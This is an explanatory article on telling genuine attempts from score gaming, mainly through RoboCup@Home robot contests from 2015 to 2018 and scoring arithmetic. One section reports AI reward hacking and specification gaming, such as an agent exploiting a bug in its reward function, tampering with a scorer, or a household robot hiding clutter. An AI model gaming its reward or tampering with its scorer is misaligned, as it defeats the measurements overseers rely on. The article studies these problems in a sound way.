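# Telling genuine task attempts from score gaming in robot competitions and AI benchmarks

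## What counts as attempting a task, and what counts as gaming its score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that people can compare systems from different groups. A robot competition does much the same in public, with referees. The designers award points for things they can see or count, and they intend those points to indicate an ability, such as handling crockery or repairing a program. Sometimes a system earns the points without having the ability, or without trying the task at all. Both robots and AI agents, which are software systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, have done this. In *RoboCup@Home*, Matamoros, Seib and colleagues (2019) reviewed eleven years of one robot contest and asked whether a score reflects "an actual attempt to solve the task or just point-chasing".

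RoboCup@Home is an annual competition, started in 2006, for service robots, which are meant to help in people's homes one day. The robots enter an arena that resembles an apartment and have to do household tasks on their own, such as following a person, putting away groceries or setting a table. Referees watch each run and award points according to a rulebook. Matamoros and colleagues, who had competed and refereed there since 2007, warn that a score often depends on the referee's own view of whether the robot solved the task as the rules require, and that this view may drift over the years. The organisers also change the rules, points and difficulty every year, so scores from different years can't be compared directly. Matamoros and colleagues therefore reviewed the contest using rulebooks, videos, the teams' papers and their own memory of the runs. They report, for instance, that every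 team in the 2017 table-setting test went for the objects that were easy to grasp.

### A robot told to set a table

Suppose a robot has to lay a table. Under the rules, it earns 10 points for each of two cups it brings and 100 points for putting a knife and fork in their places. Points for completing part of a task, like those for the cups, are *partial credit*. The *scorer* awards the points and may be a referee, a sensor or a program.

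A *genuine attempt* is behaviour aimed at the outcome the task was designed to test, whether or not it succeeds. A robot that drives to the drawer, grips the fork and then drops it has made a genuine attempt. *Score gaming* is behaviour selected because it earns points, without pursuing the outcome the points stand for. Engineers may select it when they plan a run, or a training procedure may select it by keeping whatever behaviour scored well, so the robot itself doesn't need to have a motive.

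A score sheet that shows 20 points out of 120 could come from any of three kinds of run. The robot may have brought both cups and then fumbled the cutlery, which is an honest failure. Its software may have crashed after it brought the cups but before it reached the drawer, leaving the cutlery goal untried. Or the team may have known that its gripper could not manage a fork and programmed the robot to fetch two cups for the 20 points and stop. This third case is *point-chasing* (some writers say score chasing), which means collecting the easy points of a test within its rules while leaving its central task untried.

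A score sheet with the full 120 points can be just as hard to interpret. The robot may have found, grasped and placed the cutlery, or it may have carried a knife and fork in a spring-loaded tray and tipped them onto the tablecloth. The tray is a *bypass*, a device or aid that earns a goal's points without using the ability the goal was meant to test. If the test required autonomy and a team member secretly steered the robot by remote control, the team was cheating, because it broke a rule to get the points.

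Whether a run counts as a genuine attempt can depend on how much of the test one considers. The robot that fetches two cups and stops makes a genuine attempt at each cup, and its 20 points are good evidence that it can carry cups. Its run is point-chasing only when judged as a response to the instruction "set the table". It therefore helps to assess each goal separately before assessing the total.

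Robot contests have had to deal with such cases almost from the beginning. The American artificial intelligence association AAAI started its robot competitions in 1991, and *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, 2011) repeats an account of the early years in which entrants found themselves explaining that they had done well through good science, not loopholes or last-minute hacks. The paper's own examples come from later contests. In RoboCup's small-size football league, robots carried a "dribble bar", which brushes the ball from above so that it moves with the robot in any direction, almost as if the robot had picked it up. Such devices are legal and easier to build than intelligent play, which they replaced. In the 2005 contest for rescue robots, a team could multiply its score by detecting the same victim with several sensors. A human operator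 could spot a victim through the robot's camera, then flag the same victim again with a heat, motion or carbon dioxide detector, so the team earned extra points for extra hardware without finding any more victims.

### Equal averages from unequal teams

A little arithmetic shows how much information goes missing when referees record only points. For each goal *i* in a test, let *m*ᵢ be the points it carries. Let *a*ᵢ be the *attempt rate*, the share of runs in which the robot tries that goal at all, and *s*ᵢ the *conditional success rate*, the share of tried goals that it achieves. The average score over many runs is then

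*S* = Σ *m*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

where the sign Σ means that one adds up the products for all the goals.

Suppose a goal is worth 100 points. A team that tries it in every run and succeeds 5% of the time averages 100 × 1 × 0.05 = 5 points. A team that tries it in one run out of ten and succeeds in half of those tries also averages 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 points. Over twenty runs, each team can expect one score of 100 and nineteen zeros. More scores would not help tell the teams apart, because each has the same 5% chance of earning the points in any given run. Telling them apart requires a record of whether the robot tried in each run.

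If the organisers made both teams try in every run, the team that always tries would stay at 5 points, while the other might rise to 50. The second team might also score much lower, because it may have been trying only when the fork was conveniently placed. One success in two tries is also compatible with almost any underlying success rate. Reports of a conditional success rate should therefore include the number of tries and some indication of how the team chose them.

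Sensible engineers chase points because of the same arithmetic. Suppose the robot in the table-setting example has time for either the two cups or the cutlery. The cups, at 90% reliability, bring an average of 2 × 10 × 0.9 = 18 points, and the cutlery, at 5%, brings 100 × 0.05 = 5. A team doesn't need to be cynical to choose the cups. The cutlery would be the better choice only if the team raised its success rate above 18% or the organisers raised the prize above 360 points.

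The formula holds only if every point comes from a run in which the robot tried the goal. If the scorer also credits some untried runs, because of a cheat or a mistake, each goal needs a further term, *m*ᵢ × (1 − *a*ᵢ) × *g*ᵢ, where *g*ᵢ is the share of untried runs that the scorer credits. If that share is 5%, a robot that never moves will also average 5 points on the 100-point goal.

### Reward hacking and specification gaming

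Score gaming also occurs in AI training, where one name for it is *reward hacking*. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program called the reward function scores the system's actions and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early source for the term *reward hacking*, describes a hypothetical agent that gets an enormous reward by exploiting a buffer overflow in its reward function, a programming error that lets data spill into memory where it does not belong. From the agent's perspective, the error is just part of the environment, so exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy. The paper also identifies a cause that requires no programming error, Goodhart's law. A designer chooses a measure that correlates closely with success at the task, but the correlation breaks down once a system optimises the measure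 hard.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into *reward gaming*, where the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards, and *reward tampering*, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. For example, a robot might be rewarded for each fork that a camera program counts. If the program counts anything long and shiny as a fork, laying out strips of foil would be reward gaming, while rewriting the program's count would be reward tampering.

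Specification gaming is a wider term than reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It doesn't require a robot or training, and one of their examples is a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers. Reward hacking is the special case in which a trained system exploits its reward signal or the program that scores it. In practice, usage is looser, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two under one heading. It credits Skalse and colleagues with a formal definition from 2022, under which a reward function is hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward, the quantity the designer cares about. It adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree by that definition.

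*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour. It makes a useful distinction for robots between systems that satisfy the letter of a badly chosen objective and systems that break a constraint the developers took for granted and never built into the environment. Its household example is of the first kind. People want a clean house with everything in its place, but the robot is rewarded for little visible clutter, so it hides things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

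All of these definitions depend on what the designer intended, which is not always easy to determine. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable tricks to welcome discoveries, such as Move 37, with which the program AlphaGo astonished Go experts in 2016. They concede that there is no objective way to tell the two apart. They also point out that the purpose of the test matters. An agent that finds a loophole has done well if a researcher wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given number, but it has failed if someone wants the table set. The same run can therefore legitimately count as a success in one study and as gaming in another.

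### Players, triflers and cheats

The philosopher Bernard Suits addressed a version of this problem in *The Elements of Sport* (1973), where he distinguished a runner's goal of crossing the finish line first from the goal of winning the race. A runner who cuts across the infield may cross the line first, but he has not won, because winning requires getting there first by means the rules permit. The rules of a game are meant to forbid the most efficient means, and players accept them because otherwise there would be no game to play.

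In his later book *The Grasshopper*, Suits sorted participants by whether they recognise a game's rules and its goal (quoted in Mitchell, *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*). Players recognise both, triflers recognise only the rules, cheats recognise only the goal, and spoilsports recognise neither. A team that honestly tries to place the cutlery and fails is a player, and a team that uses a hidden remote control is a cheat. The point-chasing team looks like a trifler, since it keeps every rule and does not care whether the table gets set, but it cares a great deal about its ranking. *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (The Marginalian, 2026) reprints Suits's remark that someone who cheats at cards to gain the pot has changed his end from winning a game to gaining money. A team can also change its end from setting the table to finishing third, without breaking any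 rule.

The bypass fits this scheme less well because of what robot contests are for. Suits imagines a traveller, Smith, who wants to get from A to C for a concert and cannot see why anyone should forbid the convenient route through B. His acquaintance Jones is in a race whose point is to reach C without going through B. A householder is like Smith, and is satisfied if a spring-loaded tray puts the cutlery on the table every evening. Contest organisers, like Jones, care how the result is reached, though not for the sake of play. They want to infer from a robot's success with a fork that it could also handle a spoon or a wine glass, or work in another apartment, and the tray supports no such inference. If their rules allow the tray, a team that uses it has broken no rule, but its 100 points are still not evidence that its robot can grasp.

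Referees in human sport have had to judge effort as well as rule-keeping, and the best-known recent case shows how hard that is. At the 2012 London Olympics, the women's doubles in badminton began with a group stage, and the top two pairs in each group went through to the knockout rounds. A pair's group and rank fixed its place in the knockout draw. *Lentius, Inferius, Debilius* (2015), an article on the ethics of not trying, explains that teams therefore knew in advance whom they would meet and whom to avoid. On 31 July, a Chinese pair and a South Korean pair, both already through, played a match whose winners would face another strong Chinese pair. *Olympics badminton* (BBC, 2012) reported a series of basic errors and a first game whose longest rally lasted four shots. The referee came on court to warn the players. The Koreans won 21–14, 21–11. In a later match between a second South Korean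 pair and an Indonesian pair, the referee held up the black card that signals disqualification, then withdrew it when the Indonesians protested.

The next day the Badminton World Federation (BWF) announced in *London 2012* (2012) that it had disqualified all four pairs, on charges that included "not using one's best efforts to win a match". Nobody could have detected that offence from the score alone, since 21–14, 21–11 is unremarkable. The signs were in the rallies and in the draw, which gave the pairs a reason to lose. One of the Chinese players, Yu Yang, said instead that they had qualified and were saving energy for the knockout rounds. Resting and losing on purpose can look much the same to an umpire. The BWF did not have to decide between them under this charge, because a pair that is resting is not using its best efforts either.

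Many people thought the ruling was wrong. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, *Philosophy and the Badminton Scandal*, called it absurd to have a rule that athletes must try to win, and said that the organisers should change the draw if they disliked its effects. It also argued that athletes do many things that foreseeably reduce their chances, such as throwing tantrums and staying up late, without being ejected. Treating the badminton players differently assumes that intending to lose is worse than knowingly making a loss more likely, a distinction the post rejects. The games scholar Jesper Juul (2012), in *Losing a Match to Win the Tournament*, observed that the pairs were doing their best to win the tournament, if not the match. *Lentius, Inferius, Debilius* takes the middle position that some failures to try are legitimate strategy in keeping with a sport's ethos, while others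 deserve condemnation.

Someone who only wants to learn from a score doesn't need to settle much of that dispute. Whether Yu and her partner meant to lose or were saving energy, the match was poor evidence of how well they play badminton. Similarly, in a robot contest, you can't tell from a point-chasing team's score whether its robot could have handled a fork. This is true even though the team has done nothing that deserves punishment and the critics are probably right that the remedy is to change the format.

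### Four questions to put to a score

What an observer can usefully ask, then, is less about blame than about what happened and why it paid. Four questions cover most of it:

1. Did the system reach the intended outcome?
2. Did it use the intended ability?
3. Did anyone break a rule?
4. Would the behaviour change if the scoring changed?

For the robot told to set a table, with the cutlery as its central goal, the answers come out as follows.

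| Behaviour | Outcome reached? | Ability used? | Rule broken? | Different under other scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | No | Yes, without success | No | Probably not |
| Goal left untried | No | No | No | Only if the points were the reason |
| Point-chasing | Only the easy parts | Only on the easy parts | No | Yes |
| Bypass | Yes | No | Depends on the rulebook | Yes, if the device stops earning points |
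| Cheating | Sometimes | Usually not | Yes | Usually |

Each question needs different evidence. Someone has to look at the table, not only at the scorer's output, to check the outcome. An observer has to watch the run or inspect the machine to learn which ability the robot used. The question about rules needs some care because not every infringement is cheating. Suits notes that some rules carry a fixed penalty, and that a hockey player may be tactically right to break one and accept the penalty. A contest that lets robots receive help for a known points deduction has similar rules.

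The question about scoring is the hardest because it concerns a run that has not taken place. Sometimes a team says what it was trying to achieve. Otherwise, the best evidence comes from organisers who change the points and watch what the teams do next. Anderson and colleagues, who helped design the humanoid robot contest HuroCup, built such a change into the format. They had a single robot enter eight events and added up its scores, so a motor fitted for weight lifting would make the same robot top-heavy when it had to balance.

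## RoboCup@Home, 2015 to 2018: robots that went after the easy points

RoboCup@Home's organisers have changed how they award points several times since 2006, at first to learn which abilities were improving and later to get more robots past the front door. Each change also gave teams a new reason to try some goals and skip others, so the history of the scoring helps in interpreting the very low scores of 2017.

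### All or nothing, then one step at a time

In 2006 and 2007, a robot got all of a test's points for completing it and none otherwise. A robot that found the right drink but dropped it at the guest's feet scored the same as one that never left its starting place. According to Iocchi, Holz and colleagues (2015), in *RoboCup@Home: Analysis and Results of Evolving Competitions*, the organisers gave up this system because they could not reward partial success or work out which abilities were improving.

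From 2008 they divided each test into phases. A robot kept the points for every phase it completed, but had to complete each phase before starting the next. In the Cocktail Party test, the robot enters a room, finds guests who are waving, takes their drink orders, fetches the drinks from the kitchen and brings them to the right people. A robot with a broken arm could now earn points for finding the guests and understanding their orders. Iocchi and colleagues saw another advantage in the fixed order, since a robot with one excellent ability and several poor ones would get stuck early and generally score below a robot that was average at everything.

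The fixed order also had a drawback, described in *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (Matamoros, Seib and Paulus, 2018). From 2010, a robot normally started a test by waiting at a closed door, noticing when someone opened it, driving in and receiving a command. A robot that failed to notice the door opening or misunderstood the command could not continue. Loose USB connectors and noise in the hall made both failures more common, and teams whose robots were good at handling objects or recognising people left the arena without showing those skills. By 2013 the technical committee, which writes the rules, had noticed that many robots were failing at things it considered more or less solved, and some could not even attempt them.

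A fixed order of steps can hide how good a robot is at the later ones. Suppose a robot notices the open door in 90% of runs, understands the command in 70% of the runs in which it gets in, and grasps the drink in 80% of the runs in which it gets that far. It will reach the drink in 63% of runs, so it can't attempt the grasp more often than that, however keen the team is to try. It will earn the points for grasping in about 50% of runs. A rival with the same arm but a better microphone would understand more commands and earn grasping points more often, so its arm would appear to be better.

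### Dividing the points among abilities

Iocchi and colleagues used the phase scores to follow nine abilities from year to year, among them navigation, person tracking, speech recognition and object manipulation. They call these abilities functionalities. For each phase of a test they listed the functionalities it required and gave each one a weight, so that the weights in a phase added up to 1. If phase *p* carries *M*(*p*) points and functionality *f* has the weight *w*(*f*, *p*), a team that completes the phase earns

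*S*(*f*, *p*) = *w*(*f*, *p*) × *M*(*p*)

points for that functionality. A team that does not complete it earns 0. Their example is a phase worth 100 points that needs navigation, with a weight of 0.7, and person tracking, with a weight of 0.3. A robot that completes the phase gets 70 points for navigation and 30 for tracking. To turn these points into a percentage, they add them up over all the phases in the contest and divide by the most that a team could have earned for that functionality:

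σ(*f*) = Σ *S*(*f*, *p*) ÷ Σ (*w*(*f*, *p*) × *M*(*p*))

The percentages had no effect on the ranking. The committee used them to decide which parts of the contest to make harder.

In an invented second phase, worth 50 points, the robot has to drive to a shelf and take down a tin. Navigation has a weight of 0.2 and manipulation 0.8. If the robot completes the first phase but not the second, its navigation score is 70 ÷ (70 + 10) = 87.5% and its manipulation score is 0 ÷ 40 = 0%. Navigation loses 10 points even if the robot parked perfectly in front of the shelf and then dropped the tin. Iocchi and colleagues acknowledge that when a robot does not complete a phase, they know at least one functionality was unsuccessful but can't tell which, because they have no access to the robot's internal state. They also had to estimate the weights from experience, since the right weights depend on how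 each team built its robot.

The formula has a more serious limit when used to judge whether robots were trying. It records 0 for a phase the robot tried and failed, for one the team left out and for one the robot never reached. A robot that tried to take down a tin and failed gets the same result for that phase as one that parked in front of the shelf because nobody had programmed it to do so, or one that never got through the door.

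The organisers' own accounts of gesture recognition show how hard it is to tell a failed attempt from no attempt. The best score among the finalists was 0% in both 2008 and 2009. Iocchi and colleagues count gesture recognition among the functionalities that "completely failed" in the early years. *On RoboCup@Home*, by Holz, Ruiz del Solar and colleagues, describes the same zeros as a skill "not developed at all", although the two papers share three authors. The two descriptions point to different remedies, because extra points may attract teams that never tried but do little for teams that tried and failed.

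The organisers acted on the second reading and made gestures both compulsory and worth more points. In the 2010 version of Follow Me, a test in which the robot follows a person, the person had to communicate with the robot from a distance, where gestures work better than speech. The best score rose to 62% that year and to 100% in 2011. Since the score rose from zero to 62% in one year, teams could probably have developed the skill earlier, and the zeros seem to reflect their interest more than their ability.

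Robots could also earn points for an ability they had not used. In a fetching test of 2008 and 2009, the robot had the target object's rough location, and no other objects were there. As Holz and colleagues point out, it could succeed by grasping whatever it found, without recognising anything. In 2010 the organisers placed eight objects around the apartment, four to fetch and four to ignore. The best score for object recognition fell from 39% to 6% that year. Iocchi and colleagues attribute the fall to a larger set of objects and to new tests in unfamiliar places. Some of the earlier 39% may also have been credit for recognition that robots had not needed to do, depending on how the committee had weighted the phases.

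### The 2015 rules

The published accounts give different reasons for the next big change. Iocchi and colleagues point to the finalists' best scores, which rose from an average of 40% across all functionalities in 2013 to 75% in 2014. Under their method, a rise that sharp calls for new rules. Matamoros and colleagues describe a decline up to 2013, followed by a special test of basic skills in 2014 in which most robots did badly. Both accounts can be right, because the percentages cover only the finalists, while the special test concerned the whole field.

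In 2015 the organisers filled the first stage with tests of separate abilities, such as navigation, tracking people, understanding speech and handling objects, plus one test that combined them. Each team ran each ability test three times, and its score was the average of its best two runs. This was meant to reduce the role of luck, since most tests had previously run only once and a team could lose all its points to a single fault.

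Dropping the worst run also raises scores even if the robot doesn't improve. A robot with an even chance of earning full marks in any run of an all-or-nothing test averages 50% with one run. With three runs and the best two counted, it gets full marks half the time and half marks three times in eight, averaging about 69%. Scores from before and after the change would therefore not be comparable even if the tasks were identical.

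The second stage kept tests with a sequence of goals, but a robot could now skip a goal, or receive help with it, unless the next goal logically depended on it. The organisers had started adding such shortcuts in 2014. Holz and colleagues explained that shortcuts let referees evaluate abilities that an earlier failure would have hidden, and make the contest more attractive to watch.

It also helped the organisers find out what was going wrong. By 2014 robots were so bad at understanding spoken commands that the organisers let teams use other interfaces, and in 2015 they prescribed QR codes. According to Matamoros and colleagues, the codes did not solve the problem. The committee concluded that robots struggled mainly to work out what a command meant, not to recognise its words.

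Matamoros and colleagues credit the new rules with a good deal of improvement. The separate tests helped teams find their weaknesses, and scores rose in 2016. Robots that might once have got no further than the door could now show the audience something, and frustration among the teams almost disappeared. But the gap between the two stages widened, performance fell in tests that combined several abilities, and the rules encouraged what the researchers call score chasing.

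From 2015, the organisers added new challenges to the second stage, many of them as bait. These included describing an object the robot had never seen, guiding a person, avoiding tiny or reflective obstacles, and pouring a drink. Teams chased points by going for the easy goals and barely attempted the new challenges, even after the organisers raised the rewards.

Raising the value of gestures had seemed to work in 2010, but the organisers had made gestures compulsory at the same time. Under the 2010 rules, a robot that could not complete a phase also lost every phase after it, whereas in 2015 a robot that skipped a pour lost only the points for that pour.

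If the organisers had also made pouring compulsory at the start of a test, a robot that succeeds in 5% of its pours would have been unable to show anything else in 95 runs out of 100, which is the problem the new rules were meant to solve. Matamoros and colleagues add that teams lose interest if the difficulty rises too fast, and that they often panic and complain when the organisers announce the next year's changes.

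### The scores of 2017

In 2017 the organisers raised the difficulty again and split the contest into three leagues. In the Open Platform League, teams could still bring any safe robot that would fit into a home. Teams in the domestic league all used Toyota's HSR, and teams in the social league all used SoftBank's Pepper, both commercial robots. The review by Matamoros and colleagues covers only the open league.

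Two of that year's tests depended heavily on handling objects. The rulebook, *Rules & Regulations* (van Beek, Holz and colleagues, 2017), placed Storing Groceries in the first stage and the table-setting test in the second. The table below gives the five best scores in these tests and in the manipulation tests of the two previous years. Matamoros and colleagues reported the scores as percentages, and the points in brackets are calculated from those percentages and the maximum for each test.

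| Rank | Manipulation 2015 (max. 200) | Manipulation 2016 (max. 240) | Storing Groceries 2017 (max. 250) | Set a Table 2017 (max. 390) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% (85) | 26.3% (63) | 6.0% (15) | 5.1% (20) |
| 2 | 26.0% (52) | 14.6% (35) | 5.2% (13) | 5.1% (20) |
| 3 | 21.0% (42) | 9.6% (23) | 3.2% (8) | 2.6% (10) |
| 4 | 15.0% (30) | 6.3% (15) | 3.2% (8) | 2.6% (10) |
| 5 | 12.5% (25) | 5.4% (13) | 2.0% (5) | 2.6% (10) |

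In Storing Groceries, practically no team tried to move an object, so most of those few points must have come from other parts of the test. Every team in the open league also skipped the optional goal of opening the cupboard door. In the table-setting test, teams passed over the cutlery and the pouring in favour of objects that were easy to grasp. Scores of 10 and 20 points would fit one or two small successes per team, though the totals alone can't confirm that.

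The table-setting test is better evidence of point-chasing than Storing Groceries. In the table-setting test, the observers saw robots go for some objects and not others, which looks planned. In Storing Groceries, they saw robots that did not try to move anything. A team may plan that too, but it also happens when a robot fails to find the shelf or runs out of time.

In the contest's general-purpose tests, a robot receives a randomly generated command. Matamoros and colleagues report that no team had chosen the categories of command that called for reasoning about the surroundings and for understanding natural language. This is clearer evidence of a deliberate choice than an untried goal, which may only mean that the robot's software crashed.

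Robots also had to describe people or find someone who fitted a description, using features chosen either at random or by the robot. Most robots found the right person, although their descriptions were not very accurate. Matamoros and colleagues infer that the robots relied partly on rules of thumb that improved their chance of success. They conclude that the tests could not measure how well the robots identified people in general.

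The tray goal produced a real counterpart to the spring-loaded cutlery tray imagined earlier. The organisers had introduced tray carrying as a manipulation challenge, but teams in the open league mounted a custom tray on the robot's body. This bypass is no evidence that the robot can hold a tray level in its hands.

### How large a reward would have been enough

The earlier sum comparing cups with cutlery left out the time each goal takes, which can matter as much as the reward. The following figures are invented. A pour is worth 100 points, takes three minutes and succeeds 5% of the time. Moving a cup is worth 20 points, takes one minute and succeeds 70% of the time. In three minutes, a robot can expect

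- 100 × 0.05 = 5 points from one pour, or
- 3 × 20 × 0.7 = 42 points from three cups.

For the pour to match the cups in expected value, its reward would have to be 8.4 times as large, or 840 points, which is more than twice the 390 points available in the whole table-setting test of 2017. Doubling the reward would bring the pour's expected value to only 10 points. Matamoros and colleagues do not say how far the organisers raised the rewards, so the increases may have been too small.

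The team could also build a better robot, but a 100-point pour has to succeed 42% of the time to score as much on average as the cups. A team that practises enough to double its success rate from 5% to 10% would still score far more with the cups. It therefore has little reason to practise pouring for the contest unless it can see a way to reach about 40%, which it won't reach without practice.

The example assumes that there are always more cups to move. If a five-minute test has only two cups, the robot can try both and still have three minutes left. It then loses nothing by trying the pour, so even 5 expected points are worth having. Expected points can therefore explain the skipped pours only if the robots were too slow to finish the easy goals, or if pouring had drawbacks left out of the example, such as liquid on the electronics or months of development work. The best score was 20 points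 out of 390, so it seems quite likely that the robots were slow.

Those low scores also make it more surprising that no team tried to pour. A team that pours gives up 42 points in the example, but the leading teams in the real test had only 20 points to give up. If a pour was worth anything like 100 points, a single success would have put a team far ahead, and a team that was behind had good reason to gamble. Either the real reward was much smaller than in the example, or the teams thought their chances were close to zero.

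### Other explanations for the low scores

Scores would probably have fallen in 2017 even if every robot had attempted every goal, because the tasks were harder. Iocchi and colleagues had already observed that scores fell in years when the rules changed a lot. In 2010, before robots could skip goals, object recognition scores fell from 39% to 6%, as steep a drop as the one in manipulation in 2017.

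Some of the best teams had also left. Matamoros and colleagues report that several veteran teams moved to the new standard-platform leagues and that newcomers took their places. They blame this migration, together with the harder tasks, for some of the lowest scores in the contest's history. In 2016 a team called eR@sers impressed the league by pushing down a handle and opening a door within seconds. Its robot was the model that became the domestic league's standard a year later, so the machine best suited to opening the cupboard door was in another league when every open-league team skipped that task in 2017.

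Lost experience may not fully explain the drop in manipulation scores, because it should have hurt other abilities about as much. The best score in the speech tests that Matamoros and colleagues list fell from 86.7% in 2016 to 72.5% in 2017, while the best manipulation score fell from 26.3% to 6.0%. The comparison is rough because the tests changed between the two years and the teams that left may have had the best robot arms. But manipulation scores had already fallen between 2015 and 2016, before the leagues split, even though overall scores rose that year.

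The reviewers describe teams that went for the easy objects. Neither harder tasks nor inexperience explains that choice, since newcomers who tried all of a hard task would have dropped forks and spilled water instead.

Some of the league's robots could pour. In the 2011 final in Istanbul, Cosero, a robot built by the team NimbRo, poured pancake mixture into a pan and helped a person move a table. NimbRo won the championship three times, and between 2010 and 2014 it demonstrated most of the skills that teams would later skip. Other teams repeated some of these feats in later finals, including a University of Koblenz team whose robot poured scrambled eggs into a pan in 2015. In regular tests after 2014, however, Matamoros and colleagues saw no serious attempt at pouring, stacking, carrying a tray or grasping small objects.

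A demonstration is much easier than a test because the team decides what to show and it has to work only once. Matamoros and colleagues report that referees attribute the difference to last-minute adjustment and calibration, which open demonstrations allow and which often determine whether such a feat succeeds. If the referees are right, a robot that poured well in a final might hardly ever have managed it in a test set up by someone else, and its team would have had a good reason to skip the pour.

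Point-chasing therefore seems a fair description of how teams approached the table-setting task in 2017, as long as it doesn't imply that they were holding back. They probably skipped the cutlery and the pouring because they expected to fail too often for the attempt to be worthwhile. The published results don't show that any team could have set the whole table but chose not to.

### The witnesses and their records

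Most of this evidence comes from people who took part. Everyone who wrote the review had competed in the contest and refereed it, and two of them, Memmesheimer and Paulus, also co-wrote the Koblenz team's 2017 entry paper. Matamoros sat on the committee that wrote the rules. The 2016 rulebook, *Rules & Regulations* (van Beek, Chen and colleagues), lists him as an author, as does the 2017 edition. They were well placed to see what robots did, but they were also judging their own team, their rivals and their own rules. They blame the rules at least as much as the teams, which counts in their favour because Matamoros had helped write those rules.

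An independent check would need a record of which goals the robot reached, tried and completed in each run. The published figures are much less detailed. The review gives the five best totals for each test. A chart in *Development of Human Support Robot as the research platform of a domestic mobile manipulator*, an article about the Toyota robot, gives the total points of the top three teams in Storing Groceries in 2017. No one can calculate an attempt rate or a conditional success rate from these totals.

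More detailed records may exist. The referee's sheet for robot inspection in RoboCup@Home's *Forms & Score Sheets* (2012) has separate columns for the first and second tries, and the 2017 rulebook had a section on recording data for both Storing Groceries and the table-setting test. If the score sheets, recordings or videos from 2017 survive, someone could still count how many robots reached for a fork.

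Iocchi and colleagues had seen the need for such records two years earlier. They listed questions that neither the organisers nor the teams could answer, beginning with why a test had failed, and proposed collecting the robots' internal logs, as the European contest RoCKIn already did. But the 2018 rules removed the bonus that teams had received for recording data.

### What changed in 2018

The 2018 contest offers some evidence on whether teams behave differently when the scoring changes. The new rulebook, *Rules & Regulations* (Matamoros, Rascon and colleagues, 2018), opens with a list of changes. In Storing Groceries, a robot now earned points for each object it moved, and more points than before for opening the cupboard door. A dishwasher challenge, sponsored by Procter & Gamble and with its own award, replaced the table-setting test. The robot had to clear a table and load the tableware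 into a dishwasher.

*Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (Matamoros, Seib and Paulus, 2019), a later version of the longer paper, reports the results. Most teams in the open league still skipped the cupboard door despite the higher reward. Every team had skipped it the year before, so a few may have responded to the change, but the league had shrunk from fifteen robots to seven and the difference could be one or two teams. Robots also kept skipping the tasks that involved pouring, scrubbing spots and carrying trays.

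By contrast, several teams handled cutlery remarkably well in 2018, though no team had attempted it in 2017. They may have been able to do so all along, or they may have learned because the new challenge made it worth learning. The new task may also have been easier, since a fork going into a dishwasher does not have to end up straight beside a plate. Matamoros and colleagues do not name the teams, so we cannot tell from their account whether the same robots had ignored the forks the year before. Still, since several teams managed it in 2018, handling cutlery was probably not far out of reach in 2017.

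## How RoboCup@Home's rules price guessing, help and unfinished tasks

The 2018 contest suggests that teams respond to some rule changes and ignore others. Besides setting how many points a fork is worth, RoboCup@Home's technical committee decides the penalty for a wrong answer, how many points a robot keeps when a person helps it, and whether an unfinished task earns anything. Each of these decisions can close off one way for a robot to score without the intended ability, but several leave another way open.

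### What a wrong answer should cost

Suppose a robot has to choose among *k* equally likely answers. It earns *m* points for the right one and loses *c* points for a wrong one. If it guesses blindly, it will be right once in *k* tries, so a guess brings on average

*m* × 1/*k* − *c* × (*k* − 1)/*k*

points. Setting this to zero gives the penalty that makes a blind guess worthless:

*c* = *m* ÷ (*k* − 1)

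To stop blind guessing from gaining points on average, the penalty has to equal the reward when there are two possible answers. With three, half the reward is enough, because a blind guess is wrong twice for every time it is right. A robot that has some idea of the answer should speak when its chance of being right exceeds *c* ÷ (*m* + *c*), where *m* is the reward and *c* is the penalty. Otherwise it should stay silent, which loses no points.

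Some of the league's penalties match these values. In RoboCup@Home's 2026 test where the robot receives guests at a party, it can describe the first guest to the second. The score sheets award 20 points for each correct attribute and deduct 20 for each incorrect one. That penalty is right for a question with two possible answers, such as whether the guest wears glasses. In the Clean Up test on the April 2024 score sheets, a robot earned 100 points for putting an object in the right place and lost 50 for putting it in a wrong one. That penalty suits a choice of three places. With two places, a robot placing objects at random would gain 25 points per object on average, and with six it would lose 25.

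The formula assumes that all answers are equally likely, but the robot can choose which attribute to mention. If 95% of guests wear no hat, a robot that always says "no hat" gains 18 points on average without looking at anyone, unless the referee refuses to count the answer.

Two other rules weaken the penalty. Under the 2026 rulebook, deductions that modify an objective cannot push its score below zero. Suppose referees apply this limit to the four attributes together and the robot guesses each one by coin toss. It gets all four right one time in sixteen, for 80 points, and exactly three right four times in sixteen, for 40. Otherwise it scores nothing. Its average is 15 points, compared with zero if there were no limit.

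Teams also repeat most tests on several days, and only their best score in each test counts. With three runs and one guess between two options in each, a robot ends up with the penalty only if it guesses wrong all three times, which happens one time in eight. If the runs are otherwise identical, the penalty would have to be seven times the reward for guessing to gain nothing on average. But the same rule also makes it less risky to attempt something difficult. A team with a good score from the first day can try pouring milk on the second and keep that score if the milk spills. A robot that succeeds in 5% of its pours has a 14% chance of at least one success in three runs.

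Asking a question is often a better response to uncertainty than guessing, but the organisers also want conversation to flow. For each guest's name and favourite drink in the 2026 party test, a robot earns 30 points for stating it correctly in the introduction and loses 40 if it carries on with a wrong one. It gets a bonus of 15 points if it doesn't ask the guest to confirm what it heard. If the robot has heard correctly with probability *p* and does not ask, it can expect

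15 + 30*p* − 40 × (1 − *p*) = 70*p* − 25

points, assuming that it keeps the bonus even when it is wrong. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, it gets 30. Keeping quiet pays when *p* is above about 79%, so a robot that is 80% sure of a name should use it and be wrong with one name in five. Without the bonus, it would never lose points by asking.

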